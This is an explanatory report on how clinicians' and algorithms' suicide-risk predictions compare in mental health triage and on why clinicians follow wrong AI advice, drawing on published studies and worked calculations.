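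Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to matter in the data, but anyone who knows about the leg can see that he will probably stay at home. In triage, a broken-leg case might be a patient with a low score whose child died yesterday, or one whose high score comes from several recent emergency visits that were all for kidney stones.

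People see broken-leg cases, in which a fact missing from the formula makes its prediction wrong, more often than they occur. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Its 100 errors include 20 real broken-leg cases, and a clinician spots them all. If she overrides only those, the number of correct predictions rises to 920. But suppose she also overrides 50 others for reasons that seem just as good to her but have no bearing on the outcome. The formula was right about roughly 46 of these, so she spoils 46 correct predictions and fixes 4 wrong ones. The total falls to 878, which is worse than if she had never overridden the formula. About 24 needless overrides would cancel the benefit of the 20 good ones.

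An override makes this kind of prediction more accurate only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the clinician has to find cases in which it errs more than five times as often as usual. Few facts in mental health care are as decisive as a broken leg. Divorce may raise the risk of suicide, but the great majority of divorced people never attempt it. Clinicians also often do not find out what happened to the patient, so they get little chance to learn which of their overrides were correct.

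A clinician who raises a patient's score because of a recent suicide attempt counts the attempt twice if the formula already included it. To avoid this, she needs to know what went into the score. Clinicians at GGzE asked for this information, and the team there now plans reports that give the reasons for each alarm.

Triage differs from Meehl's problem in that a clinician can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. In the invented service that follows up 500 patients, there were 7 attempts among the 250 in the lower-scoring half of the list, or 2.8%. If a clinician worried about a group of unflagged patients of whom 3% would attempt suicide, the service would do slightly better to call them instead of patients from that half, even though 97% of her worries would be false alarms. She needs stronger grounds for overriding a flag, because a mistake takes help away from someone in a high-risk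 group.

### How well clinicians predict suicide and self-harm

The best-known summary of clinicians' accuracy is a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues. According to Kimbrel and colleagues, it estimated that clinicians correctly identified 31% of the people who went on to harm themselves (sensitivity) and 85% of those who did not (specificity). Woodford and colleagues concluded that clinicians' predictions of self-harm were too inaccurate to be clinically useful.

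Clinicians do somewhat better in the underlying totals. Kimbrel and colleagues list the 22,499 cases and calculate an AUC of 0.60 from them, but the same totals imply a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 69%. The estimates probably differ because a meta-analysis does not simply add up the patients in its studies. In these totals, 22% of the people whom clinicians expected to harm themselves did so, compared with 11% of the others. The clinicians' predictions were evidently somewhat informative, but a service that used them to decide who gets care would turn away many people in danger.

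Kimbrel and colleagues also report a 2018 study by Randall and colleagues, in which clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.73 for suicide attempts, compared with 0.67 for the Columbia scale, a widely used set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. For deaths, the clinicians' AUC was only 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.73, so they may have been worse than guessing or reasonably good. Kimbrel and colleagues take these results as support for a checklist like their own, but the figures for attempts are not evidence that replacing clinicians with just any questionnaire would help.

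*Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* reports a similar result from 483 episodes of self-harm seen at five hospitals, 30% of which were followed by another within six months. The researchers combined the best items from several risk scales, but the new scale had an AUC of only 0.56. None of the individual items outperformed the clinicians' own estimates. Combining facts with a formula does not guarantee a good prediction, particularly if the facts are weak predictors and the sample is small.

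Models that use the whole record have usually done better than clinicians when researchers tested both on the same patients. In *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, an Australian comparison, clinicians using an 18-point checklist had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.59 for high-risk events, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model. The clinicians identified 8% of the patients who had such an event within 90 days.

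The gap was smaller when Nock and colleagues studied 1,818 psychiatric patients in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital. Clinicians rated how likely each patient was to attempt suicide, in steps of 10 percentage points. Predictions from the clinicians' answers had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 within six months, compared with 0.71 and 0.65 for the model based on patient records.

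The comparison was slightly unfair to the clinicians, because they were asked what would happen if the patient went untreated, and many of the patients presumably did get treatment. When staff prevent an attempt, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. This problem affects most research on clinicians' accuracy, just as it affects REACH VET's flags. Clinicians are probably better at spotting danger than their figures suggest, although successful treatment is unlikely to explain most of the attempts they did not expect.

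Asking clinicians to consider more factors is unlikely to solve the problem. The American Psychiatric Association's guideline, as Kimbrel and colleagues describe it, tells psychiatrists to consider at least 70 risk and protective factors and then estimate risk by clinical judgment. Nobody can weigh 70 factors consistently in a 15-minute call, and it is unclear how many of them help. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) examined the structured evaluation that the VA introduced in 2019 and found only a few answers associated with later suicide, none of which concerned protective factors.

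That is a warning against lowering a patient's priority because she has children or a supportive family, but such ties may still protect some patients. A tick beside "family support" records very little about the family, and suicide is so rare that researchers can easily miss a weak association. *Suicide risk assessment*, a review of why suicidal behaviour is hard to predict, argues in clinicians' defence that although individual risk factors predict barely better than chance, no therapist would judge a patient on one or two of them.

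### What clinicians' observations add to a model

Some of the best evidence about where clinicians go wrong comes from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system. Kate Bentley and colleagues studied suicide risk assessments of 89,957 patients by 2,577 clinicians. Each clinician recorded findings on a structured form and then rated the patient's overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared these ratings with predictions from models that used all 87 items on the form. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) gives the following results for suicide attempts within 90 days.

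| Setting | Patients who attempted suicide | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of models using clinicians' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models used only what the clinicians had written down, so the clinicians had noticed and recorded useful information but lost some of it when they reduced it to a single rating. This closely resembles Meehl's distinction between collecting information and combining it. It also suggests that a service that stops interviewing patients because clinicians predict badly may no longer collect the information that a good model needs.

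The rating scale probably explains part of the gap. A clinician who rates two patients as "low" cannot indicate that one worries her more, whereas a model can give them different scores. A finer scale might therefore close some of the gap without a model. Clinicians may also choose a rating with its consequences in mind, for example if "high" would oblige them to arrange an admission. The results don't show how many false alarms the models would produce, which matters a great deal in outpatient care, where only about 1 patient in 800 attempted suicide within 90 days.

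At Vanderbilt, Wilimitis and colleagues combined the answers to the nurses' questions with a model that used patients' past records. They studied 120,398 visits, 205 of which were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. The record model alone had an AUC of 0.73 and the answers alone had 0.82. Together they reached 0.87 to 0.89, depending on how the researchers combined them.

The benefit depends on how many patients a service can follow up. The combined models identified 78% to 80% of attempts by flagging about 10% of visits. Using the answers alone, a service would have had to flag about 24% of visits, or roughly 17,000 more, to identify 77%. But when the researchers flagged only the top 5% of visits, the answers alone identified 73% of attempts, about the same as the combined models' 70% to 76%. A patient who reports suicidal intent is already near the top of the list. The record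 seems to help more with the many patients who answered "no" to everything, because it lets the service rank them.

These results come from one medical centre, where the nurses asked fixed questions. The study therefore supports talking to patients, but it provides little evidence about clinical judgment more broadly, which includes interpreting patients' answers.

Nock and colleagues tested clinicians' judgment more directly. When they added the clinicians' answers to the record model, its AUC for attempts within one month rose from 0.71 to 0.75. The test sample had only a few hundred patients, so that increase could easily be due to chance. Patients' own answers to a questionnaire on a tablet predicted attempts better than either source, with an AUC of 0.76, and all three together reached 0.78. Clinicians' answers added almost nothing to the patients' answers and the records combined. The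 questionnaire took 25 minutes on average, but 20 predictors from it worked about as well when combined with the record.

Combining clinicians' predictions with a model's also did no better than the model alone in a Swedish study of adolescents who injured themselves without suicidal intent. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to predict which patients would have stopped injuring themselves a month after a 12-week online treatment, which is close to the triage question of who can safely start with an online programme. The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

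The sample was only 138 adolescents, so the study had little chance of showing that either method worked. The clinicians' optimism is more worrying for triage. They expected 98% of the patients to improve at least somewhat, so their predictions could hardly identify anyone who needed something other than the online treatment.

### When the clinician and the model disagree

A service that uses both a model and clinicians has to decide what to do when their assessments differ. It can use them in series, so that clinicians assess only the patients the model flags, or in parallel, so that either one is enough to get a patient extra care.

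Used in parallel, the invented service's model and clinicians found 33 of the 50 patients who would attempt suicide. Used in series, where a flagged patient gets help only if the clinician agrees, they would find about 9, which is 40% of the 22 whom the model flags. The series arrangement saves a lot of time, since clinicians assess 500 patients instead of 10,000, but it misses every patient whom either the model or the clinicians miss.

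Researchers who attended a 2019 meeting at the US National Institute of Mental Health proposed choosing between these arrangements according to why the clinician's and the model's predictions disagree. If both are imperfect measures of the same risk, disagreement is mostly measurement error, and a patient rated high-risk by only one should be in less danger than a patient rated high-risk by both. It can then make sense to use the cheaper measure on everyone and reserve the more expensive one for patients who score high on the first.

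Alternatively, clinicians and models may detect different kinds of danger. Clinicians might be better at recognising a crisis this week, and models at recognising a risk that lasts for months. Clinicians might be more likely to spot patients who will attempt suicide without planning it, and models those who have had suicidal thoughts for a long time. Models might also work best for patients with a psychiatric diagnosis, and clinicians for those without one. If any of this is true, a patient who would worry only the clinician may be in as much danger as one who would worry both, and a series arrangement would never bring that patient to the clinician's attention.

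Researchers could find out whether clinicians notice what the models miss by sorting patients into four groups, according to whether the clinician, the model, both or neither considered them high-risk, and then comparing how many in each group attempted suicide. Clinicians would need to record a judgment about every patient, including those with low scores. Routine care seldom produces such data, because clinicians usually leave their opinions unrecorded or write them only in a note.

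Some indirect evidence suggests that patients' answers and the record model measure different things. At Vanderbilt, the AUC of patients' answers for predicting suicide attempts fell from 0.84 over 7 days to 0.77 over 180 days, while the record model's rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76. This pattern would be expected if conversation reveals short-term danger and the record long-term danger. But in Nock and colleagues' study, both the clinicians and the record model did worse over the longer period, so it would be premature to design a service around this idea.

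Because GGzE's suicide questionnaire takes a long time, someone proposed giving it only to patients whom the algorithm flagged. The clinical experts refused because they thought an unfinished model should not replace an established assessment, although they admitted that staff often skipped the questionnaire. They suggested that the software should instead prompt staff to complete it when a patient's notes became more negative and there was no recent questionnaire on file. Hummel and colleagues report that the team accepted this. It seems a sensible compromise, since the software can lead to more assessments but cannot cancel any.

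### Testing whether clinicians know something the model does not

A clinician can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy will not reveal this, so Alur and colleagues designed a test for this extra information. It checks whether clinicians' decisions still predict the outcome among patients whom the model cannot distinguish.

Let X be the information available to the model, Ŷ the clinician's decision and Y the outcome. If the clinician adds nothing to X, then

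Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that, among patients with the same X, the decision and the outcome are statistically independent. The researchers test this in three steps. They first pair patients with identical or nearly identical values of X. For each pair, they then toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions, and count how many decisions in the whole set now look wrong. They repeat the second step many times. If the real decisions almost always produce fewer errors than the shuffled ones, the clinicians must have known something that was not in X.

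Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard guide to that decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood results, pulse and other signs. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They also counted it as a mistake to send home a patient who returned to hospital within 30 days.

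| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

If a hospital had used the score alone to decide admissions, a cutoff of 1 would have spared some patients an unnecessary admission and missed very few who needed one. A cutoff of 7 had the highest accuracy, but the hospital would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to stay.

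The test nevertheless found that the doctors used relevant information that the score leaves out. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine of the score's inputs. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would not have changed the number of errors, because the doctors had treated both alike or both had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44 pairs where it would have, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. They had done the opposite in only 2, whereas chance alone would give about 22 of each. The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not among the score's inputs.

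This is strong evidence that the doctors had extra knowledge, but it doesn't mean they should overrule the score whenever they like. They correctly told patients apart in only a small fraction of the pairs, partly because they admitted nearly everyone. The result also applies only to the nine inputs, and a model that included more, such as the use of blood thinners, might capture some of what the doctors knew.

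The test would be harder to run in mental health care because it assumes that the clinician's decision does not affect the outcome. This was less of a problem in the bleeding study, where a specialist usually decided on urgent treatment after the emergency doctor had admitted the patient. A mental health clinician who is worried about a patient will try to prevent the event that the researchers are counting. If she succeeds, the patients she worried about will do no worse than the others, and the researchers may conclude that she knew nothing. Exact pairs would also be hard to find with 61 variables, let alone hundreds, although researchers could pair patients by their risk scores instead.

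Mental health researchers have run rougher versions of the test. Alur and colleagues note that one can also fit a model with and without the expert's prediction and compare the two on new cases. Nock and colleagues did essentially this in Boston and found a small, uncertain gain from including the prediction, while Pontén and colleagues found no gain in Sweden.

*Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the pairing method, but it tests clinicians' notes instead of their decisions. The study matched veterans who died by suicide in 2017 and 2018 with veterans at the same facility who had the same REACH VET percentile and were still alive. It then trained models on notes staff had written 5 to 30 days before the death. Because REACH VET ranked the matched patients equally, any AUC above 0.5 would mean that the notes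 contained something its variables did not.

The notes improved prediction somewhat, mainly for patients whom REACH VET ranked as low or moderate risk. Its monthly list leaves these patients out, so the finding somewhat supports using clinicians and models in parallel. The notes were of little practical use for the highest-risk patients. At the standard cutoff, the models identified none of the patients in that group who died, although their accuracy was 81%.

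Notes can help only if somebody has seen the patient. The researchers started with 4,584 veterans who had died by suicide, but excluded 38% of them because they had no notes from the period under study.

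## Why clinicians follow wrong advice: the experiments

A clinician may act on a model's answer even when they have information the model lacks. In experiments that deliberately include wrong advice, clinicians usually do worse when the advice is wrong than when it is right, but the size of the effect varies greatly. In some of these experiments, clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice.

### How a reliable tool discourages checking

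People give more weight to an adviser with a good track record. For example, a triage nurse might start using software that recommends a level of care for each caller. In the first week, she might read the caller's whole record before accepting a recommendation, and agree with nearly every one. Three months later, having learned that the software is usually right, she might read only the latest entry.

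*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions with help from either a good or a poor adviser. On average, people moved 52% of the way from their own answer towards the good adviser's, but only 26% of the way towards the poor adviser's. It makes sense to trust a good adviser more, but the software's record shows how well it does on average, while the nurse has to decide about a particular caller.

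Rare errors also make checking less rewarding. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check takes five minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If the software errs in one case in five, the nurse finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking. If it errs in one case in a hundred, she has to check for more than eight hours, on average, to find one. She also gets little practice at recognising errors, because she rarely sees them.

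A more accurate tool can therefore lead to more uncorrected errors if clinicians check it less often. If software errs in 10% of cases and clinicians check 80% of its recommendations, errors go uncorrected in 2% of cases. If a better version errs in 4% of cases but clinicians check just 25% of its recommendations, the figure rises to 3%. If they had kept checking 80%, it would have fallen to 0.8%.

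Workload makes the problem worse, because every minute a clinician spends checking the advice delays another patient. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and that people can hold only about four pieces of information in mind at once. Van Zyl cites reviews that found automation bias more common when people decided under time pressure.

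People also defer more to an algorithm when they would find it hard to check the answer themselves, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the same image again, but a mental health clinician who doubts a low score may have to read years of notes, ring a relative or keep calling a patient who does not pick up, and may still be unsure afterwards. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to use all the information they have.

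Even a clinician who looks beyond the score may be influenced by the order in which she learns things. People tend to start from the first number they consider and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If a record opens with a risk score of 0.2%, a clinician who then hears that the patient has stopped eating and given away his dog may raise her estimate but still settle on a lower one than she would have without the score.

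Anchoring can also make people rely on advice too little. In experiments on advice, people usually give their own estimate first and then stick close to it. In the earliest such study that Pálfi and colleagues describe, people mostly moved only 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. Clinicians who see the score first might instead rely on it too much, although these experiments did not compare the two orders.

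### What people looked at and what they chose

Suppose two clinicians accept the same wrong "low risk" recommendation for a patient who attempted suicide last month. The first never opened the note describing the attempt. The second read it but assumed the software had already taken it into account. The first clinician stopped checking and the second gave the software too much weight, but an experimenter who recorded only their decisions could not tell these errors apart.

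To measure complacency, researchers need to record what people checked. They can track eye movements, log which parts of the record a clinician opens, or note whether the clinician asks about suicidal thoughts. They also need to know how often the tool errs in order to judge how much checking would have been enough. To measure automation bias, they need to compare the decisions people make on the same cases when they receive wrong advice and when they receive no advice.

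Most clinical experiments measure only the participant's choice. Only one of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraises is described as an eye-tracking study. Written cases, known as vignettes, are also poorly suited to studying complacency because all the information about the patient often fits on one screen, so the participant can't open further records or question anyone.

### Antidepressant choices by 220 clinicians

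The most informative experiment in mental health care looked at how clinicians choose antidepressants. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 clinicians in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists, for *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. Like triage, choosing a drug requires a clinician to decide from limited information when several answers may be defensible.

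Each clinician saw 17 versions of five invented patients with depression. Five versions had no advice, and the other 12 had a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine-learning model but that the researchers had written. They made eight of these recommendations right and four wrong.

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice, and the researchers used the most common rating for each drug. The right recommendations were all drugs rated 1, and the wrong ones were all drugs rated 0. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. Each clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose, so the averages below are not percentages of correct answers.

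| Advice | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 |
| Right | 0.384 | 0.365 to 0.403 |
| Wrong | 0.299 | 0.275 to 0.322 |
| Wrong, with a feature-based explanation | 0.262 | 0.214 to 0.310 |

Wrong advice clearly lowered the clinicians' scores. Right advice raised them by only 0.027, which could easily be due to chance. The last row covers only the wrong recommendations that were shown with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to them. These explanations seem to have made wrong advice more persuasive, although the study did not establish that they were worse than no explanation.

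The clinicians did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They found wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), but still did worse when given them. A service would probably not detect this problem by asking its staff whether they feel misled by a tool.

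Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning were more confident but scored slightly lower, so resisting the advice did not make them better at choosing drugs.

The experiment probably left out learned trust, one of the main causes of over-reliance. The researchers labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model so that clinicians would not form a general view of the system's accuracy. A clinician who used one usually reliable tool every day might follow its errors more often than these clinicians did.

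But in this experiment, over-reliance lowered the clinicians' scores less than failing to take right advice did. If they had taken all the right advice and ignored all the wrong advice, they would have scored 1 in the two thirds of advised cases where the advice was right and 0.357 in the rest, for an average of 0.786. They actually scored 0.356. About 0.411 of the 0.430 shortfall came from right advice they did not take, and only 0.019 came from wrong advice that lowered their scores. They would have scored 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation.

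This does not mean that psychiatrists should follow every recommendation a model makes. The researchers chose how often their imaginary system would be right, and they gave the clinicians no evidence that any of the models worked, so it was reasonable to be wary. The scoring was also strict, since clinicians lost half a point for preferring a drug that the specialists considered fair. Still, a system that was right twice as often as it was wrong did not help the clinicians.

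### How often advice must be right to break even

The published averages make it possible to estimate how accurate the advice would have had to be for clinicians to do as well with it as without it. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, the expected score with advice is

p × 0.384 + (1 − p) × 0.299.

Setting this equal to 0.357, the score without advice, gives

p = (0.357 − 0.299) ÷ (0.384 − 0.299) ≈ 0.68.

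Advice would therefore have had to be right about 68% of the time for clinicians using it to match unaided clinicians. The simulated system was right two thirds of the time, almost exactly that rate, so clinicians scored about the same with advice as without it.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Expected score with advice | Difference from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.350 | −0.007 |
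| 67% | 0.356 | −0.001 |
| 80% | 0.367 | +0.010 |
| 100% | 0.384 | +0.027 |

This is calculated from the averages that Jacobs and colleagues report, and it is very uncertain. If the three averages are treated as independent, their confidence intervals imply a 95% range for the break-even rate from about 34% to more than 100%. A rate above 100% would mean that even perfect advice did not help. This remains possible because the gain from right advice was so small.

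The calculation also assumes that clinicians' responses to right and wrong advice would stay the same however often the system erred, but they would probably change. People are likely to follow a tool more often as it becomes more accurate, which increases both the benefit of its right answers and the damage from its wrong ones. If clinicians accepted every recommendation, their score would equal p, and the system would need to be right only about 36% of the time to match their score without it.

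A triage service therefore should not treat 68% as a safety standard. It could use the same method with its own figures, but would need to measure how its staff perform in three conditions: without the tool, with the tool when it is right, and with the tool when it is wrong. It would also have to count some errors as worse than others, because sending a suicidal patient to an online class could lead to the patient's death, while giving an urgent appointment to someone who could have waited wastes an hour.

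### Autism referrals, mammograms and nurses' decisions

In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the decision whether to refer a child for an autism evaluation, which is closer to triage. Twenty-one clinicians, 10 of whom had not completed their medical training, each reviewed the records of four real children. For two of the children, they had software that underlined behaviour matching the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion.

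| Suggestion | Decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 66.7% |
| Right | 32 | 62.5% |
| Wrong | 10 | 40.0% |

The numbers are too small to show whether even perfect software would have helped, though the clinicians did slightly worse with right suggestions than with none. The 40% represents four correct decisions out of ten. Trainees made four of those ten decisions and got all four wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of their six right. This is consistent with trainees being more vulnerable, but one or two different answers would have changed the comparison substantially.

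The wrong suggestions also concerned only two of the eight children, and those two cases may have been harder than the others. One of the two children's records still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with only three of the six who did not see it. Some clinicians may have missed the sentence even without software to distract them, or set it aside because the researchers had asked them to judge for themselves.

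The largest effect comes from radiology. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

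These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without any. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, but only a very large difference in difficulty could explain a fall from 80% to 20%. The early run of correct suggestions may be one reason the effect was so much larger than among the psychiatrists, who had no chance to get used to a single system. Another may be that neighbouring categories on the rating scale are hard to tell apart, so a suggestion that is one category out can look plausible.

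Experience seems to have protected the radiologists somewhat, but Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial in which faulty advice from a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. A language model can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis as fluently as for a right one, so the physicians may have had little warning from the wording. Sánchez regards the evidence of harm from AI advice as weaker than the evidence of benefit in tasks such as cancer screening, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from studies with important design limits.

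A pilot study of nurses suggests that distrusting advice is not enough either. For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel, without verifying their credentials. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The advice was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

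Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). They also gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before learning which ones were wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they accepted about 66% of all recommendations from a system that was right only 48% of the time, even though they saw its errors as they went along. Some may have had doubts but nothing better to suggest.

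The first four recommendations were right, and 28 of the 68 participants then accepted the first wrong one. That is fewer than accepted the later wrong ones on average, so this study offers little support for the idea that a short run of success makes people careless. Participants who rated their trust in one recommendation highly tended to do the same for the next, but this could simply mean that some people give higher ratings than others.

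The study is a poor test of time pressure. Half the participants had 45 seconds for each case and accepted 51% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 49% for those without a limit. But the two groups saw different cases, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers in the timed group as rejections. The study also had no condition without advice, so it can't show whether a nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake alone.

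### Clinicians who resist advice

Other clinicians rely on AI much less. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, summarised by Choudhury and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin conditions with advice from an AI. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice, but overall they relied little on the AI and mostly trusted themselves. They were specialists doing a familiar task, whereas the nurses were judging diagnoses they might not usually make.

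However, clinicians who rely little on advice can still be misled by it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that accuracy was significantly lower with wrong advice than with no advice. It also reports that right advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This is probably an odds ratio, since the probability could rise tenfold only if unaided doctors were right at most 10% of the time.

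Physicians can also fail to benefit from a tool that is much better than they are. Sánchez reviews a trial of difficult diagnoses in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%.

Psychiatrists may be particularly reluctant to accept advice from software. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues asked 83 psychiatrists, most still in specialist training, to read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told half the participants that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the other half that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them.

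Participants rated correct recommendations 3.61 on a five-point scale when they believed a psychiatrist had written them, and 3.13 when they believed an AI had. They rated wrong recommendations low whatever the label (1.86 and 1.75). One of these was to reduce the dose of a drug that was helping the patient, which a psychiatrist could easily recognise as a mistake. The preference for human advice may not be pure prejudice, because participants could reasonably assume that a psychiatrist who had met the patient knew more about her.

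The summaries were harder to judge. Participants rated bad ones 2.95 on average, compared with 3.60 for good ones. One bad summary left out the drug's side effects and important sources of stress in the patient's life. A reader can spot a strange recommendation just by reading it, but has to check the full note to find a missing fact. This is a concern for triage, because a clinician who reads a summary to save time is unlikely to read the full note as well.

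Maslej and colleagues measured opinions, not treatment decisions. The psychiatrists in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment also had a lower opinion of wrong advice, but they still chose worse drugs after seeing it. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a clinician would have rejected the advice in practice.

In the experiment closest to using a risk score, 157 family doctors in England read 20 vignettes about patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, they estimated the probability of cancer and said how likely they were to make an urgent referral. They then saw the estimate from an established risk calculator and could revise both answers.

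Pálfi and colleagues measured how far the doctors moved:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − calculator's estimate).

A doctor who first says 20%, sees a score of 4% and changes her answer to 12% has moved halfway, so the weight she gave the score is 0.5. The average weight was 0.54, but few doctors moved halfway. Doctors ignored the score in 29% of responses and adopted it completely in 27%. The more certain they were of their first estimate, the less they changed it.

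The score changed the doctors' risk estimates much more than it changed their decisions. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) found that the doctors became more or less inclined to refer in 26% of responses, but switched between referring and not referring in only 3%. English guidelines recommend referring patients whose cancer risk is at least 3%, and the share of decisions that met this standard rose from 63% to 68%.

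The doctors responded more to warnings than to reassurance. The odds that they would change their inclination to refer were about three times higher when they had underestimated the risk than when they had overestimated it. One doctor said that high scores affected the doctor's own answers but low scores made little difference. If mental health clinicians respond the same way, a low suicide-risk score would influence them less than a high one. That would be fortunate, because a falsely low score is usually more dangerous than a falsely high one.

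These results do not show how well the doctors would have resisted bad advice, because the researchers never gave them any. The calculator had been validated, so ignoring it was probably a mistake more often than not. The doctors also had to write down their own estimates before seeing the score, and Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that they might have relied on it more otherwise. Most triage software does not include this safeguard, though a service could introduce it.

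### Suicide-risk scores and real patients

No published experiment appears to have given clinicians deliberately wrong suicide-risk scores. *Perception of Suicide Risk in Mental Health Professionals*, one of the nearest studies, examined how psychiatrists, nurses and social workers judged a fictitious patient. It concerned their own perception of risk, not their response to an algorithm. The researchers also told participants that half the cases under review had ended in suicide, a far higher proportion than in any clinic.

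Such an experiment would be harder to design than one about antidepressants. If a patient with a risk score of 0.2% later attempts suicide, the score was not necessarily wrong, because some people whose risk is correctly estimated as low will still make an attempt. Researchers could instead swap the scores of high-risk and low-risk patients and see whether clinicians notice. If actors played the patients, researchers could also record whether a falsely low score makes clinicians ask fewer questions about suicide, which would measure complacency as well as bias.

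The existing experiments mostly test commission errors, because the software always makes a recommendation and clinicians decide whether to accept it. With a suicide flag, the greater danger may be an omission error, in which no flag appears and the clinician moves on. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when AI missed a cancer. But a radiologist in a screening programme knows she must examine every image, while a busy mental health clinician may see no reason to consider suicide during a visit about something else.

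These experiments could understate how readily staff would follow the rare mistakes of a good tool. The researchers made a third of the recommendations wrong in the antidepressant experiment and more than half wrong in the nurses' study, and people who see that many errors may become suspicious. The experiments could also overstate the problem, because participants reading invented cases for a gift card may think less carefully than they would about a real patient.

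Vignettes also force people to answer. In real life, a clinician can ask a colleague, see the patient again next week or accept only part of the advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study of intensive care in which clinicians often accepted some parts of an AI recommendation and rejected or delayed others. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more realistic experiment that addresses part of the problem. The AI gave physicians suggestions while they were still talking to a simulated patient, and the researchers still saw signs of over-reliance.

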